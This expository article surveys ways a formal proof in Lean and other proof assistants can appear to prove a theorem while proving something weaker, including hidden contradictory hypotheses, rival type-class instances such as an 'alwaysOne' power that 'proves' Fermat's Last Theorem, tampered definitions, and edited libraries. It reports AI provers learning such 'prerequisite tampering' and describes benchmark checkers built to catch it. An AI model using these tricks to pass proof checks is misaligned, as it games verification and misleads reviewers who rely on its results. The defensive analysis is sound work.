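variable (h : 2 = 3)
include h

theorem fermat : ∀ a b c n : Nat,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd h (by decide)
end

#check fermat
-- fermat (h : 2 = 3) (a b c n : Nat) :
--   0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The text between `theorem` and `:=` correctly states Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof doesn't depend on that statement. It only combines `h` with a refutation of `2 = 3`, so the same one-line proof would work for the negation of the theorem or for any other proposition.

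The kernel has checked a true implication whose premise, `h`, is false. The axiom report does not list `h` because `h` is part of the theorem's statement.

Nobody can usefully apply `fermat`, because Lean first requires a proof of `2 = 3`. This requirement protects later theorems in a library, but not a reader who takes `fermat` as the final result and has no reason to apply it.

A contradiction can be harder to spot than `2 = 3`. For example, `n < 5` near the top of a section and `7 < n` two pages later each look reasonable alone. An author can introduce such a pair by accident, for instance by copying a lemma into a section that already restricts `n`.

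The `include` line is also avoidable. Removing the binder `(Nat : Type)` from the earlier example turns a harmless assumption about an arbitrary type into a false one about the library's numbers:

```lean
section
variable [Subsingleton Nat]

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := Subsingleton.elim 2 3
end

#check two_eq_three    -- two_eq_three [Subsingleton Nat] : 2 = 3
```

The assumption is an instance parameter that mentions no other variable, so it meets the fourth condition automatically. Every theorem in the section receives it. To a reader used to Mathlib, where many files begin with a row of assumptions in square brackets, the line looks ordinary. (An instance parameter can also supply an operation, such as a new addition, and so change what a symbol means.)

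In December 2025 Rute listed ways an AI system might make a Lean proof look believable when it isn't. The most sophisticated was a bug in Lean's logic, but the trick could also be "as simple as some inconsistent variables put before the theorem". Rute thought such cases had been rare until then. Putting inconsistent variables before a theorem takes no knowledge of Lean's internals, and a person or model can do it by accident while trying to get a difficult proof to compile.

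Hidden hypotheses are fairly easy to check for in Lean, because Lean adds them as parameters as soon as it accepts the theorem. `#check` prints them even inside the section, as it did for Mr Proof, whose file had no section to close. During a tactic proof, the editor lists the hypotheses above the goal. The danger is mostly to people who read the source without running Lean on it.

### Automatically bound names

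If a name in a theorem's statement matches neither a variable nor a constant, Lean can also add it as an implicit parameter, which makes the theorem a claim about every value of that parameter. Users then don't have to declare `α` in a signature like `(xs : List α)`, where it stands for any type. This cannot happen to the library's `Nat` or `False`, because those names match existing constants.

In Lean, the option `autoImplicit` turns on automatic implicit parameters, and `relaxedAutoImplicit` extends them from names such as `α` or `x1`, a single character followed by optional digits, to longer names. Both options are true by default, according to the Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.28 (February 2026). Its example of what can go wrong is a function with the type `Answer` misspelled as `Asnwer` in its signature. Lean treats `Asnwer` as an arbitrary type and reports an error only later,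 when the function's body refers to the answer `yes`.

Mathlib turns `autoImplicit` off. Wieser (2023), in *mathlib4*, proposed the change because users had repeatedly complained that the feature was a "footgun for newcomers and experienced users alike". In a poll, 18 people preferred it off by default, five preferred it on, and five did not mind. To keep Mathlib compiling, 317 files had to turn the option back on. Mario Carneiro disliked these exceptions because a reader who opens a random file can't tell whether an undeclared name is legal there. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.18.0 (2025-04-02)* (2025) confirms that plain Lean projects and Mathlib differ in this setting, and describes editor hints that show the added names. Mathlib's setting applies only to its own build, so a project that imports Mathlib does not inherit it.

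An automatically bound name usually makes a theorem harder to prove. Suppose a writer means `N` to be a constant equal to 100 but forgets to import its definition. The statement `5 < N` then becomes a claim about every natural number `N`, which is false, so the proof fails. If a proof of such a general statement succeeds, the intended case follows from it, as with the variable named `Nat`.

The exception is an undeclared name in a place where Lean expects a proof. The name then becomes a hypothesis, and the statement gets weaker:

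```lean
theorem strange : (⟨7, h⟩ : Fin 3).val = 99 :=
  absurd h (by decide)

#check strange    -- strange {h : 7 < 3} : ↑⟨7, h⟩ = 99
```

An element of `Fin 3` consists of a number and a proof that the number is less than 3. Here `h` is undeclared, so Lean infers that its type is `7 < 3` and adds it as a hypothesis. The theorem appears to prove that 7 equals 99, but it holds only because its hypothesis is false. With `autoImplicit` off, Lean rejects `h` as an unknown identifier.

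### Sections in Rocq and locales in Isabelle

Rocq has the same device with a different display. `Section` opens a block, and `Variable` and `Hypothesis` declare what its theorems may assume:

```coq
Section Demo.
Hypothesis h : 2 = 3.

Theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3.
Proof. exact h. Qed.

Check two_eq_three.    (* two_eq_three : 2 = 3 *)
End Demo.

Check two_eq_three.    (* two_eq_three : 2 = 3 -> 2 = 3 *)
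```

Inside the section, Rocq keeps `h` out of the theorem's type, so the type looks unconditional. The Rocq manual shows that `Print` adds a note there, such as "uses section variable x". When the section ends, Rocq turns the section variables each result depends on into arguments of that result. Using `h` in the proof is enough to put it in the final statement, much as in Lean before 4.11. Anyone who checks a Rocq theorem should therefore print it after `End Demo`, whereas in Lean the position makes no difference.

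In Isabelle, the corresponding block is a locale, a named context with its own parameters and assumptions:

```isabelle
locale arithmetic =
  assumes h: "(2::nat) = 3"
begin

theorem two_is_three: "(2::nat) = 3"
  by (rule h)

end
```

Inside the locale, the command `thm two_is_three` displays `2 = 3`. Outside, the theorem's name is `arithmetic.two_is_three`, and Isabelle displays it as `arithmetic ⟹ 2 = 3`, where `arithmetic` is a predicate that Isabelle defines from the locale's assumptions. A harmless name can therefore hide an impossible assumption. Lean and Rocq print the hypothesis in full, but in Isabelle a reader has to look up the definition of `arithmetic` to find the assumption `2 = 3`.

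## Locally declared instances that change the meaning of symbols

Lean determines the meaning of `+`, `^` and numerals by searching for a type class instance, and any file can add an instance for the search to find. A theorem that uses them can therefore have a different meaning even though its text contains only standard names and no extra hypothesis. Shadowing, by contrast, mostly does not affect Lean's standard symbols. For example, `=` keeps its usual meaning in a file that gives the name `Eq` to a new relation.

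### How Lean chooses an instance

To interpret `a ^ n` when `a` and `n` have type `Nat`, Lean needs an instance of `Pow Nat Nat`, which contains one function that takes a base and an exponent. The Lean Language Reference's *Instance Synthesis* describes the search for an instance as recursive. An instance can require further instances, and if Lean can't find those, it goes back and tries another candidate.

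The Lean Language Reference traces an instance search in which Lean must show that the type `Nat ⊕ Empty` has an element. Here `⊕` combines the elements of two types, and `Empty` has none. Four instances could apply. Lean first tries one that needs an element of `Empty`, which fails. It then tries one that needs an element of `Nat`, which succeeds, so it does not try the other two.

The order of the candidates therefore matters:

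1. Instances in the local context come first. These are parameters of the theorem or definition, usually in square brackets, and instances that a `let` introduces inside it.
2. Among registered instances, a higher priority comes first. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Instance Declarations*, the default is 1000, and a declaration can set another number or use the names `low` (100), `mid` (500) and `high` (10000).
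3. At equal priority, a more specific instance comes before a more general one.
4. If there is still a tie, the most recent declaration comes first.

Jovan Gerbscheid explained the third rule in *why `priority := low` is not needed?* (Inoue, 2025). Inoue had a class that counts the arguments of a function type. The first instance covered function types, and a later one gave every type the value 0. Inoue expected Lean to use the later instance, but Lean tried the one for function types first because it was more specific.

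To override a library's instance, a writer can declare a later one for exactly the same type. Raising the priority also works, even for an instance that doesn't mention the type in question:

```lean
instance (priority := high) {α : Type} : Pow α Nat where
  pow a _ := a

theorem pow_eq_base (a n : Nat) : a ^ n = a := rfl
```

A reviewer who searched this file for `Pow Nat Nat` would find nothing.

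How far an instance reaches depends on how the file declares it. As The Lean Language Reference's *Attributes* explains, a plain `instance` is global and takes effect in every file that imports the declaring file, directly or through other files. A `scoped instance` takes effect wherever its namespace is open. A `local instance` lasts until the end of the surrounding section. (It is still a registered instance, so rules 2 to 4 apply to it, and not rule 1.)

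Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Type Classes* states that `open scoped Foo` activates the scoped instances of `Foo` without making its names available. The command `attribute [-instance]` disables an instance until the end of the section. The tutorial recommends this command only for diagnosing problems.

### Why a second instance causes no warning

Lean rejects a second top-level `Nat` because the full name is taken. An instance also has a full name, but instance search doesn't depend on it, and Lean generates one if the writer leaves it out. A second instance of `Pow Nat Nat` is a new constant under a new name, so Lean accepts it.

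A warning for every overlap would be useless, because overlaps are normal in Lean. The real numbers are a field, a ring and an additive group, and Lean can reach their addition through each of these structures. Lean users call such a pair of routes a diamond. Large libraries contain many diamonds. Baanen (2022) counted over 600 classes and over 8,000 instances in Mathlib in February 2022.

A diamond is harmless if both routes lead to the same operation, and Lean's search assumes that they do. The Lean Language Reference describes this as assuming that instances are "morally canonical", meaning that any instance the search finds should be as good as any other. Lean stops searching once it finds a complete answer, so it cannot report a competing instance as it does an ambiguous name.

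The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* says that Lean assumes one instance of each class per type. VayusElytra (2024), in *Number of instances of a type class*, asked what happens to objects with several structures of the same kind. Paul Rowe answered that the usual solution is a type synonym, a new name for the type that can carry the second structure. Mathlib does this for the lexicographic order on pairs. But this is a convention, and Lean doesn't stop a file from declaring a second instance on the original type.

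### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

On 1 January 2025, Lee (2025), in *Cheating at proofs using multiple instances*, posted an "easy proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Here it is with the hypotheses written as implications and with new names for the instance and the two theorems:

```lean
instance alwaysOne : Pow Nat Nat where
  pow _ _ := 1

@[simp]
theorem pow_is_one (a n : Nat) : a ^ n = 1 := rfl

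theorem fermat : ∀ a b c n : Nat,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  simp
```

The `@[simp]` attribute adds `pow_is_one` to the `simp` tactic's rewrite rules. In `fermat`, `simp` replaces all three powers with 1, then proves the remaining goal, `1 + 1 ≠ 1`, by arithmetic.

Without the first declaration, the conclusion of `fermat` would elaborate to this expression, in which `instPowNat` is the standard instance in the Lean of that time:

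```
@Ne Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat instPowNat) a n)
    (@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat instPowNat) b n))
  (@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat instPowNat) c n)
```

With the declaration in place, it elaborates to this:

```
@Ne Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat alwaysOne) a n)
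    (@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat alwaysOne) b n))
  (@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat alwaysOne) c n)
```

One constant has changed, in three places. To interpret `^`, Lean searches through `instHPow` to the class `Pow Nat Nat`, where `instPowNat` and `alwaysOne` have the same priority and are equally specific. Lean chooses `alwaysOne` because it is more recent. The first expression therefore unfolds to `Nat.pow`, and the second to the number 1.

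The proof uses none of the three hypotheses. It would also work for exponents 1 and 2, where the real statement is false, so a mathematician who read the proof would be suspicious. The statement itself looks normal because Lean normally hides instance arguments when it prints, so `#check fermat` shows `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` and the expected hypotheses. The same command revealed `hack.sqrt` by its prefix and the hidden assumption `2 = 3` by its binder, but to see `alwaysOne`, a reader has to make Lean print the hidden arguments or, as Lee suggested, trace the instance search.

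Lee pointed out that the instance would be much harder to spot in a long file, far from the theorem. It could also be in an imported file, since a plain `instance` is global.

### A zero that equals one

Matt Diamond replied with a new instance for a numeral. In condensed form, and with a name added:

```lean
import Mathlib

instance oneAsZero : OfNat Nat 0 where
  ofNat := 1

theorem one_eq_zero : (1 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
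```

The class `OfNat` has two parameters, a type and a raw number. The standard instance `instOfNatNat` covers every raw number, whereas `oneAsZero` covers only 0. It is both more specific and more recent, so Lean chooses it for the numeral `0` and keeps `instOfNatNat` for `1`:

```
@Eq Nat
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 0 oneAsZero)
```

Both sides unfold to the number one, so `rfl` proves the equation. Other numerals keep their meaning, including `10`, because Lean reads `10` as a single raw number rather than digit by digit.

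Theorems that Lean elaborated earlier keep the old zero. Lean therefore rejects an attempt to prove `False` by combining `one_eq_zero` with the library's `Nat.one_ne_zero`, which states that 1 differs from 0. The two theorems refer to different zeros, even though they look like exact negations of each other.

The instance `oneAsZero` can also change a statement less obviously than in Diamond's example. After this declaration, the hypothesis `0 < a` means `a` is greater than one, so a theorem with that hypothesis no longer covers `a = 1`.

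### A correct definition with an incorrect rival

Lee also gave a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that the trick doesn't work on, shown here with different variable names:

```lean
theorem fermat_by_name : ∀ x y z k : Nat,
    Nat.lt 0 x → Nat.lt 0 y → Nat.lt 2 k →
      Nat.add (Nat.pow x k) (Nat.pow y k) ≠ Nat.pow z k :=
  sorry
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. `Nat.pow` names a constant, which Lean looks up without an instance search, so `alwaysOne` has no effect on it. Lean still interprets the numerals `0` and `2` through `OfNat` instances. A writer could declare such an instance to change the lower bounds on `x`, `y` and `k`, but whatever the bounds, the theorem would still be about actual powers with infinitely many exponents and would still be very hard to prove.

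Writing constants instead of symbols protects only against locally declared instances, since a file can still shadow `Nat.pow`. Statements written this way are also hard to read, and few mathematicians would want to state a long theorem like this.

Lee connected the trick to a familiar limitation of proof assistants, which can't check whether a definition matches the mathematical idea behind it. But Lee saw a difference in that the library's definition of `a ^ n` is correct, and "the problem is that it is also defined incorrectly".

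The usual advice for reviewing a formal proof is to read the definitions that the theorem depends on. A reviewer who looks up exponentiation in the library will find `Nat.pow` and correctly conclude that it is fine, but the theorem doesn't use `Nat.pow`. The reviewer has to check which definition Lean chose at that line, since this can differ between two theorems in the same file.

### Instances as parameters

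A theorem can also take an instance as a parameter. Robin Arnez gave an example in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025), a discussion of ways to make Lean accept a proof of `False`:

```lean
theorem hiThere [Add Nat] : 1 + 1 = 2
```

`[Add Nat]` introduces an arbitrary instance, which may be any function that takes two natural numbers and returns a natural number. An instance in the local context takes priority over every registered one, so `+` refers to this function and not to `Nat.add`, and the theorem means that every such function sends 1 and 1 to 2. A reader could miss this by taking `[Add Nat]` as a redundant reminder that natural numbers can be added.

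Arnez showed that `hiThere` is false by applying it to the function that always returns 0 and deriving `False`. The tactic `simp` had produced an invalid proof of `hiThere`, and Lean accepted it only because Arnez had switched off the kernel's check, which would normally have rejected it.

As with the variable named `Nat`, the added generality only makes the theorem harder to prove. The danger comes from a further assumption about the arbitrary operation:

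```lean
class Tidy (α : Type) [Add α] : Prop where
  tidy : ∀ a b : α, a + b = a

theorem add_eq_left [Add Nat] [Tidy Nat] (a b : Nat) : a + b = a :=
  Tidy.tidy a b
```

The theorem states that if an operation always returns its first argument, then it returns its first argument. A reader who skims the brackets would mistake it for a proof that `a + b = a` for all natural numbers.

The hypotheses of `add_eq_left` don't contradict each other, because the function that returns its first argument satisfies both. A reviewer who checks for a contradiction by trying to derive `False` from them won't find one. If the writer deleted `[Add Nat]`, `[Tidy Nat]` would become a false claim about ordinary addition, and the same check would expose it.

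Both brackets appear in the output of `#check`, so an instance parameter is easier to find than a registered instance like `alwaysOne`. But they look as ordinary as `[Subsingleton Nat]` did, and a writer can likewise move them into a `variable` line far above the theorem. One clue is a bracket on a concrete type. Brackets usually describe a type variable such as `R` or `M`, and a theorem seldom needs to assume an operation that a concrete type already has.

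### Proving basic facts first

Lee asked whether Lean users could prevent this kind of cheating automatically. Most replies proposed testing the operation. Ruben Van de Velde suggested proving facts about it, for example that 2 ^ 2 is 4 and not 1. Yakov Pechersky would have more trust in a library that also proved that infinitely many positive numbers satisfy a² + b² = c². Pechersky saw the flaw too, since an instance can do the right thing for exponent 2 and the wrong thing for all others:

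```lean
instance squaresOnly : Pow Nat Nat where
  pow a n := if n = 2 then a * a else 1
```

This instance passes both tests but still reduces Fermat's Last Theorem to `1 + 1 ≠ 1` for every exponent above 2. The same approach works against any finite list of sample values, because the writer can build the list into the instance.

Kevin Buzzard's proposal is stronger. Buzzard would prove the defining facts of each symbol in the theorem, including the rules for adding zero and adding a successor, and the fact that 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. For powers, two rules are enough:

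a ^ 0 = 1 and a ^ (n + 1) = a ^ n · a.

The first rule fixes the value at exponent 0, and the second determines each later value from the previous one. By induction, only one function satisfies both. `alwaysOne` fails the second rule at a = 2 and n = 0, where the rule would require 1 = 1 · 2. `squaresOnly` also fails the rule there.

Daniel Weber objected that the file could redefine the power after proving these facts. The objection is right, and a local instance makes the change easy to undo:

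```lean
theorem pow_zero_ok (a : Nat) : a ^ (0 : Nat) = 1 := rfl
theorem pow_succ_ok (a n : Nat) : a ^ (n + 1) = a ^ n * a := rfl

section
local instance alwaysOne : Pow Nat Nat where
  pow _ _ := 1
-- pow_is_one and fermat, exactly as before
end

theorem pow_succ_still_ok (a n : Nat) :
    a ^ (n + 1) = a ^ n * a := rfl
```

All of these theorems compile. The basic facts hold before and after the section, but they use `instPowNat`, while `fermat` uses `alwaysOne`, so a test of a symbol is valid only at the point in the file where the test appears.

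One fix is to join the basic facts and the main result with "and" in a single statement. Lean would then elaborate all of them with the same registered instances. The statement would be longer, because it would include rules for every symbol and numeral in it.

Van de Velde's second suggestion, which requires no testing, is to define the conclusion outside the suspect file and have Lean check that the proof has exactly that type. Mathlib already contains such a definition, `FermatLastTheorem`. Its stored expression includes the instances that Lean chose when it compiled Mathlib, so a later `alwaysOne` cannot change them. `simp` can't use `pow_is_one` to prove `FermatLastTheorem`, because the rule applies to a different power operation. Johan Commelin added that the imports must be in the right order, or the definition itself could pick up the bad instance.

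This is the only idea in the thread that doesn't depend on the suspect file's symbols meaning what they appear to mean, but it requires someone to have written the statement down beforehand.

A participant called Number Eighteen wondered how anyone could be confident that a gigantic proof of an important result, if produced by a language model, contained no such trick. Number Eighteen also worried that a model trained on its own accepted proofs could learn to become "an expert scammer".

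### Accidental conflicts

Lee could imagine making this mistake by accident, and Lean users do run into conflicting instances. In *duplicate instance linter*, Lau (2020) found two instances in one Mathlib file that both made polynomials into an algebra. In *diamond for monoid instance on ideals*, Buzzard (2022) reported that code by María Inés de Frutos Fernández had stopped working after a Mathlib update. Lean was finding two multiplication structures on the ideals of a number ring.

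The most common cases involve parameters. Commelin (2025), in *diamond linter*, wrote that users regularly declare `[AddGroup R] [Ring R]`. A ring already has an addition, so `R` now has two, with no assumption that they agree. The user probably wanted only one, and may be unable to prove that multiplication distributes over `+`, because `+` can refer to the addition from `AddGroup`.

The error messages don't help much. Loeffler (2025), in *Better warnings for duplicate instances*, described type mismatches in which the expected and actual types look identical when printed. Loeffler called this baffling for beginners and asked for a message that names the conflicting instances.

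In January 2026 Gerbscheid wrote a linter for the problem, and *Linter for overlapping instances* (Gerbscheid, 2026) lists the 84 offending declarations it found in Mathlib. The version that Mathlib now documents warns if two instances in a declaration's local context supply the same class. It would catch `[AddGroup R] [Ring R]`, but as documented it would miss `alwaysOne`, which isn't in any local context, and `[Add Nat]`, which conflicts only with a registered instance.

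Accidental conflicts usually make proofs fail, because the writer relies on library theorems, which use the library's instances and don't fit the file's own. A dishonest writer can avoid the library and prove a few lemmas about the new operation instead, as Lee did with `pow_is_one`.

### Isabelle, Rocq and Haskell

Isabelle doesn't allow the rival instance. Paulson (2022) writes in *Type classes versus locales* that a class attaches syntax and properties to a type "in only one way". His example is the ordering of strings. A single development cannot register both dictionary order, which puts b after ab, and an order that compares lengths first, which puts b before ab.

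*Haskell-style type classes with Isabelle/Isar* (Haftmann, 2025) gives a similar example with natural numbers, which have both their usual order and an order by divisibility. Only one can be the class instance. To use general theorems about orders with the other, a user has to apply the locale behind the class to it explicitly. Isabelle's main library already registers ordinary addition and multiplication for `nat`, so a file that imports it can't add an `alwaysOne` or an `alwaysFive`. A writer would need new notation or a new type.

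The rule protects only symbols that already have an instance, so the first file to register one can still choose a surprising meaning. In Haftmann's tutorial, for example, a class has an operation called `mult`, written `⊗`, and the instance for the integers defines it as addition.

Both systems took the idea of type classes from the programming language Haskell, which has a similar restriction. Haskell's error page *Duplicate Instances* explains that a type can have only one instance, because the compiler must be able to choose without ambiguity. The tutorial *Typeclasses* says that a comparable check for overlapping instances is hard to build in Coq because Coq's logic is so expressive.

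Rocq's type classes behave much like Lean's. The search described in Rocq's *type classes* uses both local hypotheses and registered instances. Among instances of equal priority, the search prefers the most recently defined by default. Rocq has a flag, `Typeclasses Unique Solutions`, that makes the search fail unless it has exactly one solution, but according to the manual, this can require much more computation. Lean's chapter on instance search lists no such option.

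The trick is less useful in Rocq because its standard library doesn't use type classes for arithmetic. There, `+` on natural numbers is notation for the constant `Nat.add`. The trick would work in a Rocq library that defines its symbols through classes.

Canonical structures, an older overloading mechanism in Rocq, follow the opposite rule. In an example from the Rocq Prover manual, a file defines a general comparison `==`. The expression `3 == 3` is an error until the file declares a canonical structure that links `nat` to a comparison function. If the file later declares another structure for the same key, Rocq prints a warning and keeps the first. To change the meaning of `==` on `nat`, a writer would therefore have to declare a misleading structure before the intended one, and the warning would then appear at the intended one.

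## Definitions altered beneath an unchanged statement

Shadowing and rival instances put an unexpected constant into the statement, such as `Demo.False` or `alwaysOne`, which a reader can find by printing every full name. But a writer can also keep the same constants and change the definition of one of them. The kernel's expression for the statement refers to constants only by name, so it stays the same.

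Lean's rule against defining a name twice doesn't prevent this when the original definition is missing from both the file and its imports.

### Supporting definitions supplied with a problem

An AI prover often receives a problem as a file with a few definitions and a theorem whose proof is missing. The prover returns the whole file, so it can change the definitions as well as fill in the proof. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) calls changing the definitions "prerequisite tampering" and includes it in a list of tricks based on the output of a prover that had learned to cheat.

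The team's example starts from a problem in the 2025 Putnam competition. S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to show that S contains every positive integer. The team imagines a version in which the file stores the number 2025 in a definition, `year`, and the prover changes it:

```lean
def year : ℕ := 15    -- the problem had 2025

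theorem putnam_2025_b3 :
    True ↔ ∀ S : Set ℕ, S.Nonempty → (∀ n ∈ S, 0 < n) →
      (∀ n ∈ S, ∀ d : ℕ, 0 < d → d ∣ (year ^ n - 15 ^ n) → d ∈ S) →
      S = {n : ℕ | 0 < n} := by
  ...    -- a few lines
```

(The competition asked a yes-or-no question, and `True ↔` records that the answer is yes.)

In the original problem, S must contain 1, because 1 divides every number. With n = 1 the difference is 2010, so S also contains every divisor of 2010. Each of those gives a much larger difference, whose divisors are also in S, and a solver has to show that this process reaches every positive integer. After the change, the difference is 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ = 0 for every n. Every number divides 0, so if S has any element, it contains every positive integer.

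`#check` prints the same statement for this file as for the one with the correct definition. No prefix or extra hypothesis shows the change, and printing the hidden instances doesn't show it either. The reader has to look up the definition of `year` and know what it should be.

A checker that compares only the theorem's type with the original would accept a file that redefines something the statement depends on. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark in which language models try to settle 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, treats this as a separate attack from proving a different statement. Its checker compares types to stop a different statement from being proved, and compares the bodies of definitions to stop redefinition.

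The checker makes an exception for definitions that the problem deliberately leaves blank for the submitter to fill in, which can be necessary when the answer is a formula. A 1990 Putnam problem, which the LongCat team also prints, defines a sequence T by its starting values and a rule for computing each term from the previous three. The solver must write T as the sum of two "well-known" sequences, and the intended answer is n! + 2ⁿ. If the file leaves the two sequences blank, a prover could fill in the first with a copy of T's definition and the second with zeros. The resulting theorem would be true and easy to prove, because nothing in the formal statement requires the sequences to be well known.

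### Definitions that rest on other definitions

The definition of `year` is one step away from the theorem. With one more step, the line that a reviewer is most likely to check can stay correct:

```lean
def gap : ℕ := 0    -- the problem had 2010
def year : ℕ := gap + 15
```

A reviewer who looks up `year` finds the same text as in the original problem, and has to check `gap` as well. Running `#eval year` would be enough here, since it would print 15, but Lean can't evaluate most definitions in advanced mathematics this way. A reviewer has to read those definitions, and every definition they depend on, back to a library the reviewer trusts.

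Checking the definitions behind a statement can take a lot of reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which does not yet define some of the objects involved.

A second example there is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math recently announced it had proved in Lean. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks.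 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully, and considered Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

A successful proof is good evidence against an accidental slip in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group were slightly wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. The proof is much weaker evidence against tampering, because a dishonest writer would choose a change that makes the proof easier. For example, a file could express the classification as a list of properties and state that every finite simple group has at least one of them. Changing a single property so that every group has it would make the theorem trivial. The change could be one line among the 5,600, and the rest of the proof could stay in the file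 even though the theorem no longer needed it.

Problems that depend on short chains of definitions are safer. Adamczewski chose conjectures about integer sequences partly because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so they are less likely to be misstated by accident. Reviewers also have less to check.

### Edited libraries and statement files

The chain of definitions usually ends in Mathlib, but a reviewer can trust it only if the file used an unmodified Mathlib. The line `import Mathlib` only names a module, and Lean loads whatever compiled module it finds under that name on the machine. Someone who controls the machine can edit the library before Lean loads it.

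If a submitter changed `Real.sqrt` in a local copy of Mathlib to return its argument, a file containing only `import Mathlib` and a theorem `Real.sqrt 4 = 4` could compile against that copy. Writing `_root_.Real.sqrt`, which defeats shadowing, would make no difference. Mathlib's own theorems about square roots would stop compiling, so the submitter would have to make some repairs. A definition that few theorems use would be easier to change in this way.

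AI agents often have this kind of control. In *OEIS Open*, each agent has shell access to its own Lean installation, and Adamczewski notes that the agent could in principle tamper with Mathlib, Lean itself or the file that states the conjecture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) plan for the same attack in a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems.

Both benchmarks take only the Lean source from the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access, and compile it elsewhere with a clean copy of Lean and Mathlib. The edited library stays in the container, so the proof of `Real.sqrt 4 = 4` fails. Recompiling does not catch the altered definition of `year`, which is in the submitted source. Both benchmarks therefore also compare every definition the statement depends on with their own copy.

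Compiling the source is also risky because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while Lean elaborates it, so a submission could try to alter the clean installation or the verdict. *OEIS Open* uses separate containers for compiling and for the final check. *FrontierMath Erdős* does both in one container, but compiles the submission in a sandbox that restricts where it can write, and computes the verdict outside the sandbox. In both designs, the operators still have to trust Lean's kernel, the checking program and the isolation.

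The same precaution can be hard for a human reviewer to take. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it at home. It compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic had provided access to. Nothing suggests that anyone had altered that machine, but a reviewer who wants to rule out an edited library needs to control the installation as well as start the compilation.

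### The order of imports

A clean library and a trusted statement can still go wrong if the reviewer combines the files in the wrong order. In Lee's discussion of the power that always equals 1, Johan Commelin warned against importing the suspect proof into the file that states the theorem. Suppose `Proof.lean` declares the instance `alwaysOne`, and a reviewer writes this:

```lean
-- Statement.lean
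import Proof    -- wrong order

def Goal : Prop := ∀ a b c n : Nat,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The submitter's instance `alwaysOne` is global, so it is already in force when Lean elaborates the definition of `Goal`, and all three powers equal 1. `Goal` therefore does not express Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the reviewer typed the definition as a trusted copy and its text looks correct.

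Commelin gives two safe arrangements. The proof file can import the statement, or a new file can import both. For the second, the reviewer removes `import Proof` from `Statement.lean` and adds a third file:

```lean
-- Check.lean
import Statement
import Proof

theorem checked : Goal := fermat
```

Lean now compiles `Statement.lean` without loading `Proof.lean`, and stores `Goal` with the standard power. The instance `alwaysOne` is active in `Check.lean` but can't change the stored expression. The order of the two imports doesn't affect this. The reviewer has to use the name `Goal`, because Lean would use `alwaysOne` to interpret the formula if it were written out again in `Check.lean`.

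The safe order protects the stored definition, but not the text below the import lines. `Proof.lean` could contain this:

```lean
notation "Goal" => True
theorem fermat : True := trivial
```

Lean would then parse `Goal` in `Check.lean` as notation for `True`, and `checked` would compile. Commelin's advice is enough when an honest submitter's file contains a stray instance, but if the submitter expects this check, the reviewer needs a program that compares the stored expressions directly.

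### Redefinition in HOL4 and ACL2

In Lean, a user can change a definition only by leaving out the original. Some other systems let a user redefine a name in the same session, which raises the question of what happens to theorems about the old definition.

The HOL systems differ in how they handle a name that already belongs to a constant. HOL Light's documentation for *new_definition* (2012) states that the function fails on such a name. HOL4's documentation for its own *new_definition* lists several reasons for failure, but not that one. According to HOL4's documentation for *new_constant*, which declares a constant without a value, the function overwrites an existing constant of the same name in the current theory.

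Careless redefinition would make the logic inconsistent. A participant in the mailing-list thread *article format wording about constants* gave the example of a user who defines a constant c as true, which gives the theorem c = T, and then defines c as false, which gives c = F. If both theorems concern the same constant, T = F follows, and any statement can then be proved.

A reply in *article format wording about constants* explains how HOL4 avoids this. When a user redefines c, HOL4 marks the original constant as old. The earlier theorem then amounts to OLDc = T and the new one is c = F, so they do not conflict. Constants marked as old cannot appear in a theory that HOL4 saves, so the feature mainly helps people who revise a definition several times while they work.

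Redefinition in HOL4 therefore keeps the logic consistent but can still mislead readers. A file could define `year` as 2025, redefine it as 15 much later, and then prove the Putnam problem. A reader who saw only the first definition would misunderstand the theorem.

OpenTheory is a format for exchanging proofs between HOL systems. Its kernel stores each constant together with its definition, so it treats two constants named c as different if their definitions differ.

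ACL2, a theorem prover based on the programming language Lisp, forbids redefinition by default but lets the user switch the protection off. Its manual is blunt about the consequences. ACL2's *Ld-redefinition-action* warns that "all bets are off", because theorems about a function g survive the redefinition of another function that g calls, even if their proofs depended on the old version. Unlike HOL4, ACL2 does not attach the old theorems to a renamed constant. A short session can therefore produce a contradiction:

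```lisp
(defun year () 2025)
(defthm year-is-2025
  (equal (year) 2025)
  :rule-classes nil)

:redef
(defun year () 15)    ; ACL2 asks for confirmation

(defthm fifteen-is-2025
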